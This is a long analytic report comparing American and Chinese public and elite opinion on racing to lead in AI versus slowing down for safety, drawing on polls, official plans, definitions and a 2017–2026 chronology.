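# Winning the AI race and avoiding destabilisation: what the Chinese and American publics and elites want

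## The two aims and the people who hold them

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments want to lead. Many people in both countries fear what the technology may do. Winning the AI race and avoiding destabilisation can conflict, because a country that slows down to make its systems safer may lose ground to a rival that does not.

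The conflict became public in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. President Donald Trump refused the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In a poll two weeks later, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

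The president and the worried majority may agree on some things. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump accepted that the government could put up guardrails, and also argued that winning would itself help with the risks. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want the leading systems to be American. People mostly disagree about which aim to put first when they cannot have both, and about what China would do if America slowed.

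### Terms

*Advanced AI* means the most capable current general AI systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for much the same thing. Over 100 experts worked on the report, and more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated advisers.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ widely. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI systems, lists several. The first, from a writer on international security in 1997, describes machines usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another definition is based on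 profits of $100 billion. A forecast of who will reach AGI first therefore depends on which definition the forecaster uses.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The word gained a second, official meaning in Washington on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that it uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, including a spam filter. The "SI Dialogue" that the US and China agreed on that month is therefore about AI in general. Pollsters who ask Americans about superintelligence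 now have to say which meaning they intend.

An *AI race* is competition between states or companies to build or use more capable AI first. A country can lead in building AI while trailing in using it, or the reverse. Trump's 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, describes the United States as in "a race for global technology dominance", according to the text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). The phrase does not specify an end point for the race.

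*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add the condition that people have no clear path to regaining control. They also describe a passive version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that their control weakens without any machine resisting them.

Chinese usage is less settled. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI and proposed one in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Under Li's definition, people have lost control of a system if it fails to pursue the goals they intended, or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition would include an ordinary malfunction. Li also includes the spread of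 knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists, which English-language writers usually call misuse. So a Chinese official who warns of loss of control may mean something broader than an American scientist would, and people taking a survey that translates the term word for word may not be answering quite the same question.

### Three reasons to win

People who want their country to win the AI race want it for commerce, military power or national standing, and often for more than one of these.

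The commercial case differs between the two countries. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American bet that the most advanced models will bring growth through a large jump in productivity. The stake is already large, since by the paper's account the American economy grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, excluding data-centre equipment and software. China has put smaller sums into fitting AI to manufacturing and consumer services, where it hopes to see returns sooner. It had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024. CSIS's analysts doubt that China is ahead in spreading AI through its economy, because surveys of adoption contradict one another. But their account suggests that China could profit from AI without owning the best model.

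Both governments openly give military power as a reason to pursue AI. China's State Council, its cabinet, wrote in the 2017 national AI plan that AI should raise the country's defence strength, and called for civilian and military researchers to share results (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*). The American wish to lead predates Trump's second presidency. In January 2025, Vice President Kamala Harris wrote that it was "imperative" for the United States to remain the global leader, and tied new data centres and power plants to competitive advantage and national security (Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*). Trump's policy is to sustain American "dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security (quoted in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*).

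National standing is harder to measure, though it recurs in official language. The 2017 plan calls for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Trump's renaming order opens with the claim that American scientists founded and named the field.

How much someone would lose from a slowdown depends on why they want to win. Two countries can both grow rich from AI, and a firm that sells useful software in second place still makes money. Military advantage is relative, so a general worries about the gap between the two countries' capabilities, not their absolute level. Prestige is also relative, and coming second may bring none. Someone who wants to win for commercial reasons can therefore accept a joint slowdown more easily than someone who wants a lead for its own sake, though both would tell a pollster that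 beating China matters.

### Four kinds of destabilisation

Destabilisation is harm from AI to international or domestic order. In September 2026, company leaders stressed the risk of losing control of AI. This kind of destabilisation is unusual because it would harm the winner of a race as well as the loser. A government that fears it above all has little to gain from winning.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, but each government also suspects the other of being the attacker.

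AI can lead militaries to escalate a conflict even if no system escapes human control and no criminal misuses one. AI that reads sensor data, picks targets or defends networks can shorten the time officers have to decide, and one side may mistake the other's automated action for a deliberate attack. A commander may want better military AI as protection against this danger, but acquiring it can increase the danger.

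Another danger is a "race to the bottom", which Bengio and colleagues define as competition that leads the competitors to reduce safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage. Hurried development mainly makes the other dangers more likely. For example, a developer that skips a month of testing may release a system that is easier to misuse or harder to stop. The two aims also conflict most directly here, because safety precautions slow down a developer that is trying to win.

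Chinese policy also addresses domestic order. In 2017 the State Council listed changes in employment, violations of privacy and effects on "social stability" among the challenges of AI. Americans have similar worries about jobs and about data centres in their towns. These worries affect their answers to broad questions about AI, so people who tell a pollster that AI is going too fast may be thinking of their electricity bills.

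### Publics, elites and the routes between them

The public in each country is its adult population, or in practice the adults pollsters can reach. The elites are officials, legislators, company leaders, scientists and policy scholars. In China they include the Communist Party leadership and the ministries beneath it. Members of either country's elite may disagree with one another. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slowdown in September 2026, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

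American public opinion can influence policy through elections. By September 2026 AI was a major issue in the coming midterms, mostly because of data centres. The Associated Press reported that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from these while Trump kept supporting data centres. Former President Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs. Members of Congress can also act on public opinion by passing laws or pressing the White House, but their leaders can block them. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race to China.

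Companies can influence politicians more directly by lobbying. Nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch at the White House on 29 September to discuss the risks of AI, hours before Trump signed the renaming order. American politicians follow public opinion to some extent, but they also try to change it. The Hindustan Times described the new name as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

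China has no national election in which voters could remove a leader over AI. The Party's Central Committee sets the direction, and the State Council and the ministries turn it into plans. The State Council drew up the 2017 plan to the Central Committee's requirements. Five months after that plan's release, the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, which it presented as carrying out the spirit of that autumn's Party Congress (as translated by Triolo and Kania in *Translation*).

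Expert advice is another way to influence policy. Chinese scientists and scholars have close ties to the ministries, but their influence is hard to trace from outside, and published work can show them borrowing from the government instead. Li, for example, based the Tsinghua definition of loss of control on wording from an official safety framework.

Public feeling matters in China mainly because the leadership is concerned about social stability. In its AI plan, the State Council expected AI to help the authorities keep order by letting them "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", but it also feared that AI might disrupt that order. A ministry with this outlook has reason to act if AI puts many people out of work or provokes anger online, regardless of what polls show. The plan is good evidence that officials care about stability, but it does not show how often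 they have acted for this reason or whether public opinion has ever changed an AI rule.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that poll results depend heavily on the framing of the question, the sample and the timing. For the choice between racing and caution, the most important difference in wording is between *importance questions* and *trade-off questions*. An importance question asks how much a goal matters without saying what would be given up for it, so respondents can call both leadership and safety very important, while a trade-off question makes them choose.

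Survey experiments go further by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. If those who read that China will keep racing are less willing to support a pause, the sentence about China caused the difference. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects the choice. These choices are still hypothetical, and respondents face no consequences for choosing badly. Neither method removes *self-censorship*, the habit of giving the answer that seems politically safe, which is a particular worry in China.

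Expert surveys reach people who know more and may advise governments, but they are usually small, and the specialists who answer may be the ones who worry most, or least. Official texts show what a government will commit to in public, which can differ from what its members say to each other. It helps to read both sides' versions. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "SI", as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The announcement in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

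Conduct in negotiations is the strongest evidence of what leaders want when a concession requires them to give something up. At that summit Trump accepted a channel for reporting AI incidents but told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This suggests that he would agree to meetings and messages for the sake of safety, but not to slowing AI development. But negotiators also bluff, so his refusal in September may be an opening position.

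Surveys have covered American views on AI much more than Chinese views. A database that Dreksler and colleagues used holds about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and their review concentrates on North America and Europe, above all the United States and Britain. Polls of the Chinese public are scarcer, and polls of Chinese officials are the scarcest. Outsiders have to infer what those officials want from plans, speeches and conduct in negotiations, so a confident claim about what "China" wants usually rests on much less evidence than the matching claim about America.

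### Chronology, 2017–2026

Bengio and colleagues give the dates of the international summits up to 2025. The White House gives the dates of its 2025 measures in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and Fudan University (2026) gives the dates of Trump's visit to Beijing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council releases its national AI plan |
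| December 2017 | China's industry ministry issues a three-year action plan |
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an order on safe and trustworthy AI |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain |
| May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul; US–China government talks on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden and President Xi Jinping affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
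| January 2025 | Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | AI summit in Paris |
| July 2025 | Trump releases the AI Action Plan |
| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| February 2026 | AI summit in India |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security |
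| 12–13 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Trump rejects it |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two governments agree on the SI Dialogue |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" naming order |
| November 2026 | US midterm elections; month set for the next SI Dialogue |

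## What Americans want, and what they would give up for it

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most would also accept slower development for the sake of safety. Reputable polls support both findings, and one survey found both. Which finding stands out depends largely on whether pollsters ask how important AI leadership is or ask people to weigh it against safety.

### Leadership on its own

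In spring 2025 RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent chose 10, 72 per cent chose 6 or higher, and about 15 per cent chose a number below 5. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent again chose 6 or higher.

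RAND's analysts took the survey answers as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. They concluded that Americans appear to want victory to be a top national priority. The answers don't fully support that conclusion, because RAND asked only how important AI leadership is and did not ask people to weigh it against any other priority.

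RAND's survey asked respondents how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. After adjusting for sex, age and education, RAND found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI gave American leadership higher ratings but were not noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans who want their country to lead are thinking of the opportunities in a new technology, while dislike of a Chinese lead comes from a broader view of China as a competitor.

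If RAND is right, the two sets of answers have similar totals but different causes. People who want to lead because of the opportunities might accept second place if the benefits still reached them, while people who do not want China in front would not. The evidence for this is thin, because RAND did not ask anyone for their reasons, and enthusiasts probably both use AI more and value it more. Worry about China also does not always stop people from downloading Chinese apps. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American stores.

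Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026 and got a less enthusiastic response. In its report *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, including 22 per cent who called it extremely important. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important.

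The drop from RAND's 72 per cent to Pew's 43 per cent may come from the different answer options rather than a change of opinion. Pew offered verbal labels where RAND offered numbers, and a person who picks 6 on RAND's scale could easily pick "somewhat important" on Pew's. Pew's total rises to 77 per cent when the "somewhat important" group is included. On either scale, most Americans would like the US to lead, but only between a fifth and two-fifths give the strongest answer.

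### Leadership beside other goals

Asking people about several goals gives a better idea of how much leadership in AI matters to them. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. This was the poll in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC also asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI.

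Keeping AI under human control ranked highest in the poll, with 81 per cent rating it highly important, followed by protecting American workers at 77 per cent. Only 45 per cent gave that rating to competing with other countries, according to *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*, from the Russian news agency Interfax. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, adds that most adults also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, and about half did so for technological innovation.

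AP-NORC's 45 per cent for competition is close to Pew's 43 per cent for leadership. The comparison is loose because competing and leading are different things, but it suggests that people do not rate leadership lower when they see it in a list. They rate several other things much higher, which a poll that asks only about leadership cannot show.

People may also have different dangers in mind when they ask for human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. These polls cover relations with China less than jobs or safety, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only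 5 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on US–China relations, while 57 per cent expected a positive effect on medical research.

### Leadership at a price

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a survey Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness. In the survey, 79 per cent of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure.

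If 79 per cent of a sample want the lead and 80 per cent would accept slower development, at least 59 per cent must have given both answers, so most Americans hold both views. The result is also more convincing because the sponsor wants America to compete harder and had no obvious reason to look for support for going slower.

But Gallup's respondents accepted slower development without having to say that they would let another country overtake the United States. Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, made that trade-off more explicit when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on these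 terms, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats and independents.

The word "potentially" matters because it lets voters hope that the loss will never come. The firm also published the result as a rebuttal of Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, who had all argued that regulation would make America lose its lead. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, majorities in every party group chose stricter rules over the global competitiveness of American companies. But most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's AI development.

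A poll for Fox News, a conservative broadcaster, found a similar result. In December 2025 a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly surveyed 1,001 registered voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach that would manage the risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This question gave a benefit for each option, so its wording favoured neither, but it did not require respondents to accept that a careful America would fall behind.

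The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, asked a more slanted question. In June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and taking a "careful controlled approach". TIME reported that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. The institute had described caution as a way to stop the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, so a respondent who cared only about national security could choose it without giving anything up.

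Support for restraint was lower on another question in the same poll. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. About half as many, 23 per cent, wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. This question may be the better guide to opinion in 2024, since both options let the United States use its strength.

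By September 2026 the public was at least as cautious. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9 per cent against. Given four options for American companies, 47 per cent said they should slow down and 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults earlier that month, also found a preference for slowing AI, with little support for stopping it. Yet most of its respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

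Taken literally, the CBS News respondents' answers mean that they want America to slow down and still move faster than China. That is possible if China slows down too, or if America is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. CBS News did not ask respondents which of these they had in mind, and some may not have noticed the tension between the two goals.

### How sponsors get the answer they want

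Organisations with something to promote often ask questions that leave out what people would have to give up. In 2025 TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, asked people whether making it easy for startups and small businesses to develop AI was important to help the country "avoid being overtaken by China". In TechNet (2025), 62 per cent agreed, 15 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent had no opinion. The question was about startups and small businesses, which few people object to. TechNet also reminded respondents beforehand that the states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but did not tell them what any of those bills would have protected them from.

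The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found about as much support for slowing AI development. In Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Americans probably do like both helping small firms to beat China and having proof of safety, but neither result would help a legislator much in choosing between the two.

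### When China comes into the question

None of these trade-off questions produced a majority for speed. The closest to a contrary result comes from a survey, conducted no later than mid-2024, by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican House Speaker. It asked people about limits on rapid AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent.

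In the same poll, 43 per cent, which the project called a plurality, agreed that Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. But 74 per cent did not trust the Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the United States can slow down and stay ahead by having China slow down too.

The 14-point shift is large, but it may overstate the effect of thinking about China. People answered the same question twice, with an argument for one side in between, and some may have guessed what the pollster was looking for. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

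Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, when both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. The survey, whose questionnaire is GovAI's *Appendix B*, included an experiment on a US–China arms race in AI. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about American strength, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, no message.

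Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both. The messages mostly had little effect, but the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment.

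The nationalist message might have failed because Americans had already absorbed the argument, or because a short text is too weak to change anyone's mind. Either way, the experiment gives reason to doubt that mentioning China always makes people want to race. But it predates ChatGPT, so most of its respondents had never used a system like those pollsters now ask about. They were also judging military spending, while the New Majority respondents were judging limits on AI development in general.

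### The answers side by side

| Pollster and date | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 37% chose 10; 72% chose 6 or higher |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important; 22% not too or not at all |
| AP-NORC (Interfax), September 2026 | Several aims, rated one by one | Human control 81%; workers 77%; competing with other countries 45% |
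| TechNet, 2025 | Whether easing AI development for small firms matters for staying ahead of China | 62% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | A pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | Safety rules against the fastest development | 80% rules; 9% speed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% in favour; 9% against |
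| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | Care against rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 care; 2 in 10 speed |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Stricter rules against possibly ceding the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024 | Limits against speed, before and after considering a Chinese lead | Limits fell from 66% to 50%; speed rose from 19% to 33% |

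These results are compatible because they measure different things. RAND and Pew show that Americans value leadership in AI, AP-NORC shows that they value human control and jobs more, and Gallup shows that they would accept slower development to make AI safer. Someone with consistent preferences could give the majority answer to every question in the table. That person would like the US to be first, would care more that the technology is safe, and would see no harm in helping small firms.

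The polls also differ in what Americans would have to give up for caution. Slower development is a mild sacrifice, since a country can slow down and still be ahead. Losing the lead is worse, and a China that leads the world is worse still. Support for caution seems to shrink as the loss becomes more vivid. At least 80 per cent chose safety in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls, where the only sacrifice was speed, while half of the New Majority respondents still supported limits after thinking about Chinese dominance. The Fox News poll is an exception, since 8 in 10 chose caution even though the question mentioned China. The pollsters also used different samples in different years, so the size of any such effect is uncertain.

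No pollster in the table told people how far behind America would fall, or for how long. A voter might accept a three-month delay but refuse a five-year one. The results therefore support the claim that most Americans would give up some speed for some safety, but they don't show how much of either.

### Who Americans think is ahead

How much people think the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on who they think is ahead. When Pew asked Americans in June, only 12 per cent shared Trump's view that the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36 per cent thought China was, 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the United States was ahead, at 17 against 9 per cent, but more people in both parties named China. Chatbot users were just as likely as non-users to say that China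 was ahead.

This makes the answers to Change Research's question about ceding the lead to China harder to interpret. If views in April were similar to those Pew found in June, most respondents did not believe that America had a clear lead to cede. Some may have accepted the trade because they saw no lead to give up. Others who thought that China was already ahead may have felt more threatened. Without a poll that asks the same people both questions, nobody can say which reaction was more common.

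Americans were less pessimistic when Gallup asked whether their country was gaining or losing ground in AI. In its survey, 22 per cent said that the United States was falling behind other countries, 34 per cent that it was keeping pace and 12 per cent that it was moving ahead. The remaining 32 per cent were unsure, almost the same share as in Pew's poll a year later.

People in other countries are more likely than Americans to say that China leads in AI. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a 2026 report. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of those countries, including Britain, Canada and France, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States in AI capability and innovation. The survey measured impressions, and The Next Web notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models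 on standard tests had shrunk to a few percentage points, which an ordinary user would hardly notice.

Public First found that positive feelings about AI far outweighed negative ones in the United States in 2024, but only barely by 2026. People in Asian and emerging markets remained much more optimistic. American caution may therefore owe as much to disappointment with AI as to any view about the race, since people who expect little good from AI give up little by slowing it down.

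### Party, sex and age

Republicans and Democrats disagree far more about competition than about safety. In Pew's poll, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important (both groups include people who lean towards the party). AP-NORC found a wider gap on competing with other countries, with Republicans at 63 per cent and Democrats at 36. On keeping AI under human control, the gap was only four points, with Democrats at 86 per cent and Republicans at 82. On Gallup's trade-off question, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep the safety rules.

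So a Republican who wants to win the AI race usually wants safeguards as well. But the parties differ over the pace of AI. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Trump opposes a slowdown, which puts him at odds with about half of his own party.

They also differ over working with other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara 2026) reports a Fox News poll of another 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. In that poll, 80 per cent thought regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation, but only 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favoured independence. Gallup found more support for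 working with partners when it asked about developing AI: 42 per cent wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. Support may have been lower in the Fox News poll because "other countries" can bring China to mind, whereas Gallup asked about allies.

Men care more than women about the US leading in AI. Half of men in Pew's poll called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 36 per cent of women, and RAND found a difference in the same direction. Women were more likely than men to favour the careful approach in Fox News' December poll. Pew also found that 50 per cent of college graduates rated leadership this highly, compared with 39 per cent of other adults.

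The pattern by age is harder to explain. Pew found that 56 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over thought leading in AI was extremely or very important. Only 26 per cent of those under 30 agreed, while 36 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. Younger adults also worry more about the speed of AI, according to AP-NORC, and leaned further towards careful development in Fox News' December poll. One would therefore expect them to be the strongest supporters of regulation.

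In Fox News' May poll, 66 per cent of voters under 30 wanted AI regulation to put the public before innovation, against 88 per cent of those 65 and over. Younger voters were also less likely to call federal action urgent. This may reflect distrust of the government more than trust in AI, since younger voters in the December poll tended to want the technology industry to oversee itself. But a national sample of about 1,000 voters includes few people under 30, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Older Americans strongly want both to lead in AI and to regulate it, which is a problem for politicians who present these aims as opposites.

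### How firmly people hold these views

The belief that AI is moving too fast looks solid. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said so in February, and AP-NORC found almost the same share seven months later. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's results chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". The shares for "about right" and "too slow" were both higher in AP-NORC's poll. People without a settled view may therefore choose those answers when they have no way to say they are unsure, though opinion could also have changed between February and September.

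Americans also feel more strongly about safety than about leadership. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent called it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In a Pew poll, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI. The response labels differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Worry has also grown, with 63 per cent extremely or very worried about AI in Fox News' December poll, seven points more than two years before.

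It is unclear whether these views change votes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the midterms, 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That question has the same weakness as RAND's. A voter can prefer such candidates and still choose between them on the price of food. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found in October that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025. It also found that more people wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still put it behind inflation and the economy.

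Voters who do care most about AI may not know which party to support. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, while 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 74 per cent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, even though several of the best known had just asked for the slowdown that most Americans say they want.

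## What the Chinese public says about AI, and how far to believe it

Surveys find far more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. Some analysts count this as a Chinese advantage in the AI race, because a willing public lets companies and officials spread the technology faster. Their argument depends on respondents resembling the rest of China and giving their real opinions. Concluding that the Chinese public wants to race also requires assuming that people who like AI want their country to be first in it.

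### How large the gap is

The most quoted comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. More than 85 per cent agreed in China and fewer than 45 per cent in the United States, according to the essay *China's Last Bus* in Asterisk magazine.

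The Chinese figure is harder to check than the others. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied it but may not have published it. A chart for another question in the same survey lists 30 countries, not including China. The 23,216 respondents therefore probably don't include those in China, and the Index gives no separate sample size for them.

The public relations firm Edelman gives more detail about its method. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), it surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Its Chinese sample came only from the mainland. People described their feelings about the growing use of AI as "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" or "passionate". Edelman counted the last two answers as embracing AI and the first two as rejecting it, although "hesitant" is weaker than rejection. About a third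 of people in both China and the United States chose "comfortable", so the difference between the two countries comes from how the rest split between embracing and rejecting AI.

A third source is a 2025 study of trust by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. It asked whether they relied on AI's output when making decisions and felt comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools need. According to Asterisk, 73 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI at work in this sense and 88 per cent used it intentionally, compared with about half of Americans on each measure.

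| What people said | Source | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos (Asterisk) | over 85% | under 45% |
| Embrace the growing use of AI | Edelman | 54% | 17% |
| Reject the growing use of AI | Edelman | 10% | 49% |
| Trust AI as a technology | Edelman | 87% | 32% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's working lives, not harm them | Edelman | 71% | 40% |
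| It will lift people out of poverty, not push more into it | Edelman | 73% | 33% |
| People like me will be left behind, not gain from it | Edelman | 26% | 54% |

No single percentage here deserves much weight. In Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), published a few months before the October poll, 72 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, 15 points fewer than in that poll. The American figure was 32 per cent both times. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) puts the share of Chinese who see more benefits than risks at 69 per cent, well below Stanford's number, but doesn't name the survey. Even so, the lowest Chinese figure is well above the American ones.

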